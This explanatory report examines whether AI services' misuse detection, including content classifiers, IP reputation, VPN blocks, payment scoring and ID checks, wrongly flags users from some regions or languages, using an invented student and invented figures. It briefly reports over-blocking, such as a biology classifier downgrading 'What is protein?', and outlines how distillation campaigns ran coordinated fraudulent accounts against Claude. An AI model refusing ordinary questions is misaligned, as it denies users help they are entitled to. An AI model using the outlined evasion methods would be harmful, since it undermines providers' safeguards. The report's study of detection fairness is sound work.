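# Whether misuse detection flags users from some languages and regions more often

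## What misuse detection looks at and what counts as a false flag

Misuse detection means finding users who break a service's rules or the law. Companies that run AI services, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, do this with automated checks and, in fewer cases, human reviewers. The checks use risk signals, which are observed facts that raise or lower a user's estimated chance of misuse. These include the text of a prompt, the network address a user connects from, the country of the bank that issued the payment card, and the number of other accounts that use the same card. When the estimated chance is high enough, the service flags the request or the account, which can lead to anything from a short delay to a permanent ban.

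Many of these signals vary with country and language, so innocent users in some places may be flagged more often than innocent users elsewhere because of how they connect, pay or write. Whether that happens depends on what information the service has at each stage and how it uses that information.

### From sign-up to a flagged prompt

Asha is an invented student in Delhi who writes mostly in Hindi, always connects through a mobile network and pays with a card from an Indian bank. She has no interest in hacking or weapons. The AI service she uses is also invented. It combines practices that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, though neither company necessarily follows all of them.

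Anthropic has a fair amount of information about Asha before she types a prompt. An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* lists the name, email address and phone number that a user gives at sign-up, as well as data the device sends automatically, including the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the mobile operator and the time zone setting. The company infers a country or region from the IP address and other signals, partly to prevent abuse, and according to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* users cannot switch this off.

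A service can already turn Asha away at this point. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, and OpenAI's *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" Error?* gives two possible reasons for a block: a VPN, which hides the user's real address, and an IP address from a "high-risk area". It suggests connecting from a lower-risk location if possible, but that is little help to someone who lives in a high-risk area. Asha's country is on the supported list, so she should get through. However, OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* acknowledges that people in supported countries sometimes get the error meant for unsupported ones, for instance after coming home from a trip.

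Asha then pays by card. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, using a payment method from outside the supported countries leads to a block. Asha's card is from a supported country, so it doesn't trigger a block, and it gives the service a second clue to where she lives.

Asha then asks, in Hindi, how the toxin in badly canned food paralyses muscles, because she has a biology exam. A classifier, a smaller AI system that scores text for a particular kind of harm, checks the question. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes such checks on every request to Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. If the biology classifier fires, a weaker model answers instead. Asha sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until she switches back. Some requests, such as attempts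 to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text Asha didn't write, such as a textbook chapter she uploads, could set one off.

Ordinary questions can trigger content flags. In June 2026, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade.

Suppose Asha keeps revising and several of her questions score high. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6, a large number of recent risky-looking requests can trigger extra checks on everything the account sends, including requests unrelated to biology. The checks are temporary, but new risky activity extends them, and the notice does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. If Asha instead uses the model through another company's study app, the app's developer can attach an identifier to each end user, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*.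 OpenAI can then block that one identifier, and it says it cannot currently undo the block. An app whose requests repeatedly score high gets an error and a warning email. If those requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model, so Asha could lose access because of what other people typed.

A person may review a flagged case before the provider takes further action against the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, describes how trained staff read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They then dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the account, and the user can appeal. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. A reviewer of Asha's case would need to read Hindi or trust a translation.

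The service may also ask a user to verify her identity. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported that a policy effective from July 8, 2026 lets the company require identity documents and selfies from some users. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical, government-issued photo ID and refuses student cards and digital IDs. A student who has only those can't complete the check, whatever her prompts contain.

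### Checks on content and checks on the account

Asha has gone through a content check, which looks at what a user asks, and an account check, which looks at who seems to be asking, based on location, payments, links to other accounts and earlier flags.

Some misuse is visible only in patterns of account activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies to train their own models on Claude's answers, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and nothing in its content would have justified blocking it. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations on such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. The clues included correlated IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing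 and request metadata. Anthropic responded in part by tightening verification for educational accounts, a common route for the fraud. If Asha's university had arranged her account, she would face that stricter check regardless of her own behaviour.

Outsiders can test content checks much more easily than account checks. A researcher with access to a classifier can write a thousand harmless questions in English, translate them into Hindi and count the flags in each language, without any information about users. Testing an account check the same way would take real accounts, connections and payment cards in many countries, as well as a reliable way to tell which flagged users had done something wrong. Companies hold most of that information, so outsiders have to rely on neighbouring fields, such as network security and payment fraud, where more of it is public.

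Errors in flagging content can lead to errors in flagging accounts. If a classifier flagged harmless Hindi text too often, Asha would get more content flags than a classmate writing in English, and those flags would count against her account. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for a model from early 2026, described a plan to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. The later guidance for GPT-5.6 still includes account-level checks.

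### Counting false flags

A false positive is a flag on a harmless request or on a person who did nothing wrong. Applying this definition takes care because the companies' own rules do not always separate innocent use from harmful use.

Location is the simplest example. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. A student in Shanghai who opens an account to get help with homework harms nobody but breaks that rule, so a ban is a correct flag, whatever one thinks of the rule. Banning Asha because the system wrongly placed her in Shanghai would be a false positive.

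False flags are harder to define in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives as cases where the classifier fires on content outside its scope, and that scope deliberately includes dual-use work, which could serve either medicine or weapons. If a vaccine researcher asks a legitimate question about growing a virus and the classifier sends her to a weaker model, that doesn't count as a false positive under this definition. A company's published error rate can therefore be lower than the rate at which its classifier flags innocent people.

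Most detectors produce a score, and the service flags anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users. For example, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set a classifier to flag at most 5% of harmless test conversations, and it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as Google explains in its introductory material on classifiers. Anthropic judged that helping someone build a biological weapon could be catastrophic, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology downgrades by about 85% in the company's tests. A classifier that better separates misuse from harmless use can reduce false positives without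 missing more misuse, which moving the threshold cannot do.

The remaining terms are easiest to see in numbers. The table gives invented counts for three groups of users who face the same detector.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless users | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful users | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Harmless users flagged | 200 | 200 | 520 |
| Harmful users flagged | 80 | 400 | 80 |
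| All flags | 280 | 600 | 600 |
| Base rate (harmful users ÷ all users) | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate (harmless flagged ÷ all harmless) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Miss rate (harmful not flagged ÷ all harmful) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision (harmful flagged ÷ all flags) | 29% | 67% | 13% |

Groups B and C each receive 600 flags, more than twice as many as group A. A harmless user in group B is as likely to be flagged as one in group A (200 in 10,000), and all of B's extra flags fall on people who were misusing the service. In group C, a harmless user is 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as in group A. This disparity should worry Asha, but she could not detect it from the totals alone.

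Precision, unlike the false-positive rate, measures how likely a flag is to be correct. In group A, most flags are wrong even at a false-positive rate of 2%, because so many of its users are harmless.

Real groups will rarely match as closely as A and B do. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that when the spread of risk differs between groups, a single threshold will typically produce different error rates, so a gap in those rates does not by itself prove discrimination. This is a good reason to be careful about blaming the designers, but the harmless users in group C still get the extra flags, whatever the cause.

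### Language, residence, nationality and ethnic origin

"Indian users" would be an ambiguous label for group C. Asha's language is Hindi and her country of residence is India. Her nationality depends on which state she is a citizen of. Ethnic origin is less definite, and the Court of Justice of the EU (2025) treats it as based on several factors, including nationality, religion, language, culture and background. The court holds that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to place a person in an ethnic group.

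Of these, the service can identify language most reliably, because it has the prompt. It infers residence, usually correctly, from the IP address, phone number and card. It normally has no record of nationality. If Asha were a Nepali citizen who came to Delhi to study, her Indian phone number, mobile operator, bank card and Hindi prompts would all look the same. The earlier Anthropic privacy policy has no field for nationality or ethnic origin, although a name or the content of a conversation may hint at either.

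An identity check can change that if the document states nationality, which a passport does but a driving licence may not. The Danish lender Jyske Finans asked car-loan applicants for more proof of identity if their driving licence showed that they were born outside the EU or EFTA states. Danish licences give the country of birth but not the nationality, so the lender was using birthplace as a risk signal without knowing applicants' nationality. Agence Europe's *Banks may require proof of identity* (2017) reported that the Court of Justice of the EU found no discrimination. Among AI services, Anthropic says that it uses verification data only to confirm identity and to meet its legal and safety obligations.

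When a system treats people of some nationality differently, it usually does so through a proxy, which is a signal that carries information about nationality or language without naming either. An Indian phone number is a good proxy for Indian nationality, but relying on it would misclassify a Nepali student who has one and miss an Indian citizen in Toronto with a Canadian number. This imprecision also limits what a study can show. An experiment with Hindi prompts measures the effect of language, and one with Indian IP addresses measures the effect of location, but neither measures how a service treats Indians.

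### Three separate questions

The claim that misuse detection flags some regions unfairly combines three questions:

1. Does the signal vary by region or language?
2. Does that variation raise the false-positive rate for innocent people there?
3. Has anyone shown this in an AI service that the public actually uses?

OpenAI's warning about high-risk areas shows that IP address checks flag users from some regions more often, because the location itself is the signal. It doesn't show whether innocent users from those regions are wrongly blocked more often. Cloudflare might block few innocent users there or a great many, and finding out would require comparing the share of harmless visitors who get through from those areas with the share from elsewhere.

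The third needs either a test on the live service or figures from the company. Published totals are little help. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a count of 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 but does not split it by country or language. Even with a split, a reader could not tell a country like group B from one like group C without knowing how many of the banned users were harmless. Some countries would also have high totals even if every ban were correct, because the company also bans accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions.

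## IP addresses, VPNs and client software

When Asha opens the service, it receives her IP address before she types anything, and that address may already have a bad reputation. Suppose somebody used it last week to try stolen passwords on a shop's website. The shop, or the security company that protects it, couldn't identify the person, so it recorded the abuse against the address and lowered the address's score. Anyone who uses the address next starts with that low score. Sites can use this score, known as IP reputation, to block visitors, slow them down or make them solve a puzzle first.

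Asha can inherit a spammer's score if her internet provider gives her an address that the spammer had yesterday, or puts them both behind the same address at the same time. Cloudflare's *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021) compares an IP address to a postal address, where any number of people may live. It says the traditional view treats IP addresses more like phone numbers, which people block after several spam calls.

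The risk of being blocked for someone else's abuse rises sharply with the number of people who share an IP address. If each user has a 0.1% chance of abusing a website, and the site blocks an address after a single case of abuse, then a user named Asha who shares her address with 499 other people has a 39% chance of losing access because of one of them. This is because the chance that none of the 499 abuses the site is 0.999 to the power of 499, or about 61%. Her risk would be 0.3% if she shared the address only with three relatives at home, and 86% if she shared it with 1,999 strangers.

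Everyone in this example is equally likely to be honest, and nobody looked at Asha's country, but she is still in something like group C from the earlier table, with an ordinary base rate and a high false-positive rate. Real systems are usually less crude. Many wait for repeated abuse, and old scores can expire. Abusers may also cluster on a few addresses, which leaves more of the others clean than the calculation assumes. But as long as a site punishes the address, it will punish more innocent people for a stranger's behaviour when more people share each address.

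### Why people in some countries share addresses

IPv4, the older and still dominant addressing system, has room for only about 4.3 billion addresses. In *One IP address, many users*, a study Cloudflare published in October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed trace the regional gap to the internet's early history. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks decades ago. By the early 2010s the regional registries had run out of unallocated addresses, just as many more people in Africa and Asia were coming online.

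Providers there had many customers and few addresses, so they turned to carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT), which puts many customers behind one public address. Mobile networks use it heavily, and people in poorer countries often get online mainly by phone. Giotsas and Fayed find the highest ratios of users to addresses in Africa and South Asia, and the greatest reliance on CGNAT in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. In Africa, more people also share each CGNAT address. Customers don't choose to share addresses, and most don't know that they do.

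*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measured sharing differently, using traffic logs from a large content delivery network (CDN), a company that delivers other firms' websites from its own servers around the world. One household's traffic varies irregularly from hour to hour, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly over the day. The researchers labelled an address "massively shared" if its traffic followed that smooth daily pattern. When they merged the traffic of single-customer addresses as a test, it took between 45 and 160 of them to produce the pattern, so a labelled address probably serves at least 50 to 100 customers.

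Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses were massively shared, yet they carried 41% of IPv4 traffic. Among ordinary internet providers, the share of traffic from such addresses was 54% in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, compared with 29% in North America, 23% in Europe and 20% in Oceania. Some countries were far above their continent's average. In Nigeria, 83% of IPv4 traffic came from massively shared addresses, and 92% of that was mobile. In Somalia the share was 97%.

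These are shares of traffic, not of people, and the method probably misses some sharing where the CDN has few users. But the regional pattern agrees with Cloudflare's. Sharing rose from 36% of IPv4 traffic in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025. The newer system, IPv6, has enough addresses for everyone, but in Africa less than 20% of the massively shared traffic came from networks that also offered it, compared with about half worldwide.

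Asha always connects through a mobile network, so she very likely shares an address. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, lists India among the three countries with the most CGNAT addresses, along with Brazil and the United States. That ranking partly reflects the countries' size, so South Asia's high number of users per address matters more for her.

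### How often websites slow down shared addresses

Giotsas and Fayed also studied what happens to people behind these addresses, for which they first needed a list of addresses of known type. They used more than 9,000 volunteer-hosted devices to run network tests that can reveal an extra layer of address translation between a customer and the internet. They also searched public address records for terms such as "cgnat", then checked that the providers used the technique. For VPNs and proxies, which also put many users behind one address, they used public directories and their own subscriptions. The resulting list had more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, about 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and close to 900,000 addresses that each served a single customer.

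They then trained a classifier to tell the types apart, mainly by the variety of devices and destinations in an address's traffic. It correctly classified 98% of addresses from parts of the network that were not in its training data. Most of its errors were VPN and proxy addresses that it labeled as CGNAT.

They used that classifier to compare how Cloudflare's systems and its customers treat the different types of address. Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated program). The median share of requests labelled as bots was 4.8% for CGNAT addresses and 4.7% for others. The averages differed more, at 7% for CGNAT addresses and 13.1% for others, because some single-customer addresses send only bot traffic, while a shared address nearly always has many human users. On this evidence, the bot detector was not biased against shared addresses.

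Cloudflare's customers, the companies whose websites it protects, however, set rules that rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as other addresses. A rate limit refuses further requests once an address has sent more than a set number in a given time. If a site allows 100 requests a minute, 500 people sharing an address who each load a page in the same minute will exceed the limit, while one person running a program that copies the site at 90 requests a minute will not. The harm therefore came from rules that treat an address as one person, which a site owner can write without thinking about users in Africa or India.

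The threefold figure refers to addresses, not innocent users. Giotsas and colleagues report that a CGNAT address sends 16 times as many requests as an unshared one, so any single request may well be less likely to hit a limit on a shared address. But a limit on a shared address can affect everyone using the site from it at that moment. The study doesn't show how many of those people were harmless, or track bad scores as they pass from one user to the next. It also compares types of address worldwide rather than visitors from different countries.

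Even so, the study is good evidence that a regional signal leads to unequal treatment, because shared addresses ran into limits more often despite having less bot traffic on average. It is not evidence about any AI service. OpenAI is a Cloudflare customer, but the study doesn't name the customers whose rules limited the shared addresses. Cloudflare said in 2021 that it would raise rate limits for addresses it recognised as shared, a remedy discussed in a later section.

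### VPNs and Tor

OpenAI gives VPN use as one reason for a Cloudflare block. A VPN routes a user's traffic through another company's server. People can use VPNs to hide abuse, but many employers also use them to protect company networks, and many individuals use them to keep their browsing private. *Characterizing the VPN Ecosystem in the Wild* (Maghsoudlou, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2023) found 9.8 million VPN servers worldwide and traced 2.6% of all traffic at a large European internet provider to them.

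Censorship is another reason people use VPNs. Services that disguise VPN traffic have gained users especially in countries with heavy censorship or laws against personal VPN use, according to *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2024). A student whose government blocks foreign newspapers may keep a VPN running all day, including when she opens an AI service to revise biology, while a student in Toronto can read the same newspapers without one. VPN use therefore varies with how governments behave, and a service that treats all VPN users as suspect adds another obstacle for people whose governments already restrict their access.

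AI companies have a particular reason to look at VPNs, because a VPN can hide that a user is in a country the company doesn't serve. But detecting a VPN doesn't let them tell that user from a nurse in a supported country who connects through her hospital's VPN.

Tor hides users more thoroughly than a VPN. It passes traffic through several volunteers' machines, and websites receive only the address of the last one, the exit. In 2016, Khattak and colleagues tried to reach every IPv4 address from Tor exits and from ordinary connections. *“Do you see what I see?” ask Tor users* (2016), their article on Bentham's Gaze, reports that at least 1.3 million addresses that would accept an ordinary connection refused one from Tor. At least 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular websites also blocked Tor users. Websites sometimes block VPN users too. *ICLab* (2019), a project that measures censorship through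 VPN connections, had to take care not to mistake these blocks for government censorship.

These studies show that many sites refused visitors based on the exit address, before seeing what they did. Because the studies measured only refusals, and abusers also use Tor and VPNs, we can't tell how many of the refusals affected harmless people. The 2016 figures are also not a guide to how today's AI services treat Tor.

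### Blocking a whole country

The researchers ended their post on Bentham's Gaze by asking who besides Tor users faces this kind of blocking. Two studies from 2018 looked for it by country.

*Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues, 2018) began with a colleague's trip to Ghana. She couldn't open a furniture shop's website there, and PayPal demanded a code from her phone, which was in the United States. A dating site displayed a notice that it blocked all traffic from Africa. The researchers tried about 7,000 web addresses from 16 locations. They found 42 websites that were always available in the US and never in Pakistan, and confirmed that 14 of them were doing the blocking themselves. For the African locations, they confirmed the same for 13 of 19 websites. They counted only the clearest cases, so the true numbers were probably higher.

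They could seldom establish a motive, but on web forums they found site owners worried about fraud and about the cost of serving regions that brought in little money. They also cite earlier research by Burrell, who found administrators on one forum describing Africa as a source of abuse with no legitimate users. Some advised others to block the whole continent because of abuse from one part of it. Such a block costs a site with few African customers almost nothing. The World Economic Forum's *Why geoblocking means the web is no longer worldwide* (2018) points out that blocking a country may also be easier than securing a vulnerable system.

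McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *403 Forbidden*, tested about 8,000 popular websites from home connections in 177 countries. They counted a site as blocking a country only if it showed a page that explicitly gave the visitor's location as the reason. The four countries blocked by the most sites were all under US sanctions: Syria (71 sites), Iran (67), Sudan (66) and Cuba (66). China and Nigeria were each blocked by 11 sites and Russia by 10, while the median country was blocked by three.

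Outright blocks were rare for most countries in 2018, and where they were common, the likely reason was sanctions law. The count leaves out puzzles, security checks and refusals without a stated reason, which a site suspicious of a visitor from Lagos probably uses more often than outright blocks. It can also go out of date quickly. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 286 of the most popular domains (about 3%) blocked all the Russian connections in a study by Ramesh and colleagues, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes tools for getting around censorship.

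A country block also depends on knowing where an IP address is. McDonald, in *Web really isn't worldwide*, calls this "notoriously unreliable" and expects that some users lose access because a database puts them in the wrong place. Hsu and colleagues are more confident because the commercial database they used is advertised as 99% accurate at country level, and other studies have found different databases broadly consistent on countries. Both can be right, because a 1% error rate on a service with 100 million users would put a million people in the wrong country, though most would be placed in another country that the service supports and never notice.

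### Automation, client software and time zones

Services also look at the software that sends a request. Asha uses a browser, but a programmer may write a script that sends hundreds of questions, or use an app that another company has built on top of the model. Abusers also automate their requests, so services treat automation as a sign of possible misuse.

Systems that detect automated traffic don't necessarily make more mistakes in some countries than in others. When McDonald and colleagues loaded websites with a research program, about 30% of the refusals from sites on Akamai, a large CDN, were false alarms, meaning that a real browser in the same place could load the page. Nearly the same set of sites wrongly refused the program in every country tested, because the program looked suspicious everywhere.

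Automation is also becoming a less reliable sign that no human is involved. Hsu and colleagues saw an AI search engine's traffic rise and fall over the day as human traffic does, because the search engine fetched pages whenever somebody asked a question.

A user's region matters more directly when they reach a model through an intermediary. The Chinese AI companies described earlier, which copied Claude's answers, bought access from commercial resellers, according to Anthropic. On November 20, 2026, OpenAI began screening outside services that give users direct access to its models, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) had reported it would. A model-copying operation and a student's homework questions may reach a provider through the same reseller account. If the provider closes the account, the student loses access too, as Asha would behind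 a blocked address.

In April 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, with an undisclosed check. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that, for users who connected through an intermediary, the program checked whether the computer was set to one of two Chinese time zones and whether the intermediary's web address pointed to a Chinese domain or AI company. It recorded the result by changing the date format and an apostrophe in the hidden instructions that accompany each request. A user would not notice the difference, but Anthropic could read it. Schmalbach, a software developer who inspected the code, found that it did not look up the user's IP address or check for a VPN.

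After a user exposed the check on Reddit, an Anthropic engineer called it an experiment against unauthorised resellers and model copying. He said stronger protections had since replaced it and the company was removing it. The Chinese authorities nevertheless warned users about alleged "security backdoor vulnerabilities" and told them to uninstall the tool (Hale, 2026, *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*). Anthropic defended the check as a security measure.

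This is the clearest case of an AI provider building a regional signal into its own product, but it doesn't show that innocent users were harmed. Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the episode when Malwarebytes wrote about it, and the engineer didn't explain what the company did with marked requests. The mark would have misdescribed some people, such as a German engineer on a three-month posting in Shanghai whose employer sends all its AI traffic through a gateway to track costs. She would have matched on the time zone, though probably not on the web address, and the effect would depend on how much weight Anthropic gave each clue.

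### Working hours and language as clues to an operator

People who run an influence campaign or a hacking operation as a job often work office hours and write to the model in their own language. Investigators can use both facts, but to answer different questions at different stages of an investigation.

Suppose a service has ten million users, and one operation uses 100 accounts to write in Mandarin on weekdays from nine to six, Beijing time. Suppose also that 200,000 innocent users fit the same description. This is plausible because Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan are in Beijing's time zone and have many Mandarin speakers. If the service flagged everyone who fits, it would catch the whole operation, but only about one flag in 2,000 would be correct.

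Now suppose the service has already linked the 100 accounts because they used the same payment card and sent near-identical prompts. Investigators now have to work out which of a few plausible groups is behind the accounts, instead of searching for the culprits among ten million people. Language and hours of activity are useful for this. They would count against a group based in Moscow, for instance, but would not prove that the operators were in Beijing rather than Taipei.

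Timing is much stronger evidence of misuse when it fits a pattern that few innocent users share. Anthropic attributed one of the model-copying campaigns to the Chinese company MiniMax from request metadata and technical infrastructure, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, the accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Coordination across a network of linked accounts distinguishes this switch from ordinary users trying a new model on its first day.

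Companies have reason to investigate who is behind an operation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) refers to state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. A news article in Russian is usually harmless, so investigators have to look at other evidence from the account, and they may be tempted to treat the language as a substitute for that evidence. A later section covers how separate clues add up.

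### Rules that bar a country or an owner

Rules that bar a whole country, such as the one that shuts out the student in Shanghai, apply to people regardless of what they do, unlike the attempts to find misuse discussed so far. Anthropic lists "account creation from an unsupported location" as a reason for a ban, alongside repeated violations of its usage policy, and keeps its list of supported regions in a separate policy.

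Anthropic's rule covers ownership as well as location. The policy in force since November 12, 2026 bars people and businesses in unsupported regions from using Claude, along with companies elsewhere that are controlled from those regions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Anthropic cites national security as its reason for not offering Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If Asha took a job at the Delhi office of a Chinese-owned phone maker, her employer could not give her Claude at work, but she could still use her own account at home.

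The same rule applies to organisations under Russian control, including those that use Claude through cloud platforms, according to the business daily Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026). Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) reported that the rule dated from 2025, although other Russian outlets had announced a new ban on employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad.

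Enforcing such a rule requires detection, which again risks false positives. According to Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, Anthropic stepped up its checks in mid-2026 after reports that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, were getting around the restrictions, partly through overseas entities. A firm in Singapore with a Chinese founder and Singaporean owners could easily look like one of those entities, but banning it would be a mistake because it would be eligible under the rule.

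Individuals can face a similar problem when a service uses nationality as a clue to where they live. In October 2026, users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). As EconoTimes describes it, Anthropic's rule depends on residence and company control, not citizenship. A Russian citizen who lives in Lisbon and works for a Portuguese company should therefore be eligible, and a ban because of her passport would be a false positive by Anthropic's own standard. The complaints don't show whether that happened, because people who lose an account are more likely to post than people who keep one, and readers can't check where the users lived. Some holders of Chinese passports said they had lost their accounts after verification,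 while others said they could still use Claude. Inconsistent review could produce that pattern, as could a system that weighs the passport along with other signs of residence.

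## Payment cards, phone numbers and identity documents

Once Asha passes the checks on her connection, she pays for a subscription, and the service has to decide whether the card is hers. If a thief had paid with it, the real owner would notice the charge and complain to her bank. The bank would then take the money back from the seller, which is called a chargeback. The seller usually owes a fee as well and can't recover whatever the thief has already used. A card can also link accounts, as it did in the model-copying campaigns against Anthropic.

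### How a card payment gets its score

The first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, and therefore the country. They usually also show whether the card is credit, debit or prepaid. A fraud system compares the issuing country with the billing address and the location of the IP address. It also checks whether the card or email address has led to chargebacks before, and whether someone has just tried several other cards on the same device. According to *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (M Y, Ravindran and colleagues, 2022), commercial systems combine hundreds of such facts. The result is a score, usually from 0 to 100, which the seller can use to accept the payment, decline it or ask for more proof, such as a code from the bank.

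A mismatch between the card's country and the IP address's country is useful evidence of fraud because people often use stolen card numbers far from where the owner lives. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and that 40% of the fraudulent payments and 2% of the genuine ones have a mismatch. That makes 200 fraudulent payments and 1,990 genuine ones with a mismatch. About 9% of mismatched payments are fraudulent, compared with 0.5% of all payments, so a seller has good reason to look more closely at the mismatched ones.

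But most people with a mismatch are still honest, and some groups have one far more often than others. If 60% of recent migrants pay with a card from their home country, an honest migrant is 30 times as likely to produce a mismatch as the average honest customer. The Nepali student in Delhi may be using a card from a bank in Kathmandu because she doesn't yet have the papers to open an Indian account. Travellers can have a mismatch while they are away, and people who use a VPN or whose IP address is listed in the wrong place in a database can have one at home.

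People in countries where few banks issue cards that work abroad have a harder time passing payment checks. A student in Lagos might borrow her cousin's British card, which is foreign and in the wrong name. Or she might use an app to buy a virtual dollar card, which is a prepaid card from an American bank with an American billing address, and use it on a Nigerian connection. Fraudsters also like prepaid and virtual cards, because they can get many and discard them, so the type of card counts against her too. If she is the only one of her friends with a working card and pays for all their subscriptions, the accounts will look coordinated.

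Many banks in the United States, Canada and Britain will compare the billing address a customer enters with their own records, but many banks elsewhere don't offer this check. A matching address therefore can't count in favor of an honest customer of one of those banks.

Chargebacks also give an incomplete record of who is honest. A seller eventually learns from a chargeback that it accepted a fraudulent payment, but it may never find out that it declined a genuine one. A seller that declines most cards from one country will therefore collect few examples of honest customers there, and its next fraud model will be trained on that lopsided record.

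It's also hard to tell who declined a payment. Asha's bank might refuse the charge because she hasn't switched on international payments, and she would see much the same error as if the AI company's fraud system had refused it. So a high rate of failed payments from India wouldn't show that the company distrusts Indian cards. OpenAI's rule against payment methods from unsupported countries also doesn't reveal how much a mismatch or a prepaid card counts against a customer from a supported country.

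### A fraud model that never saw the country

A company could try to avoid these problems by withholding the customer's country from its fraud model. M Y and colleagues at Adobe tested such a model on a commercial dataset of online transactions. They left out every attribute they considered sensitive, including country, because US anti-discrimination law treats explicit use of a protected attribute as one form of discrimination. The model still flagged genuine payments more often in some countries than in others, and the share of fraud it missed also varied by country. Other inputs probably indicated the country, as the location of an IP address would.

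M Y and colleagues rejected the obvious remedy of accepting the same share of payments from every country, because fraud rates differed significantly between countries. They thought this might be because some countries punish online fraud more strictly. Suppose 1% of payments from one country and 10% from another are fraudulent, and the seller must accept 95% from both. The seller would then have to decline 5% of payments from the first country, at least four-fifths of them legitimate, and let through at least half the fraud from the second.

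They came closer to agreeing with a rule called equalised odds, which requires the same false-positive rate and the same share of fraud caught in every country. But making the rates exactly equal often requires some randomness, so two customers with the same score can get different answers. Traffic and fraud also change from day to day, which makes equal rates hard to maintain. The rule also gives false positives and missed fraud equal importance, although their costs depend on what the seller sells. A seller may lose very little when a thief gets a download, but much more when a thief gets a laptop.

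Their relaxed version allows some variation. A country passes if its false-positive rate is within a set number of standard deviations of the average across countries:

mean − *n* × standard deviation ≤ country's rate ≤ mean + *n* × standard deviation

The same test applies to the share of fraud caught, but a seller can choose to enforce only one of the two. The experiments used *n* = 2.

To meet this test, the method gives each country its own threshold without changing the model. It tries a range of thresholds, such as every hundredth from 0.60 to 0.90, and records each country's error rates at each one. For each country, it discards the thresholds that give an unusually high false-positive rate, then picks the remaining one that best balances catching fraud against flagging genuine payments. If the resulting rates still fail the test, it discards more thresholds and picks again.

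The researchers report that this considerably reduced the gaps and brought every country within the permitted range. For the country with the most transactions, the final false-positive rate was 0.09%, against 0.10% for all other countries together. For the country with the fewest, it was 0.08%, against 0.07% elsewhere. A standard method for equalised odds also brought the false-positive rates close together, but they were higher, at about 1% in the first comparison and 2% in the second. The new method flagged far fewer genuine payments, although it usually missed somewhat more fraud. Its miss rates also stayed uneven, at 25% in the country with the most transactions and 35% elsewhere.

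The relaxed test is very lenient because a large gap between countries also widens the permitted range. Suppose five countries have a false-positive rate of 1% and five have a rate of 9%. The average is 5% and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, so anything up to 13% passes. All ten countries pass, even though honest customers in five of them are nine times as likely to be flagged as those in the other five.

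The method also needs a lot of data, so customers from the smallest markets would gain the least. Every country in the study had at least 10,000 transactions. In a country with 500 genuine payments and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a seller would expect 0.5 false flags, far too few to set a threshold.

M Y and colleagues also found that adjusting the thresholds by currency evened out the results by country, because currency is a good proxy for country. This helps explain why deleting the country from the model's inputs didn't make the errors equal. The study is good evidence on that point, but it covers online payments in general and identifies countries only by number. It doesn't show that any AI company's payment checks have the same gap.

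### Phone numbers and fraud by text message

Asha may also have to confirm a phone number by typing in a code that the service texts her. This is a small nuisance for one person, but somebody who wants a thousand accounts needs many phone numbers.

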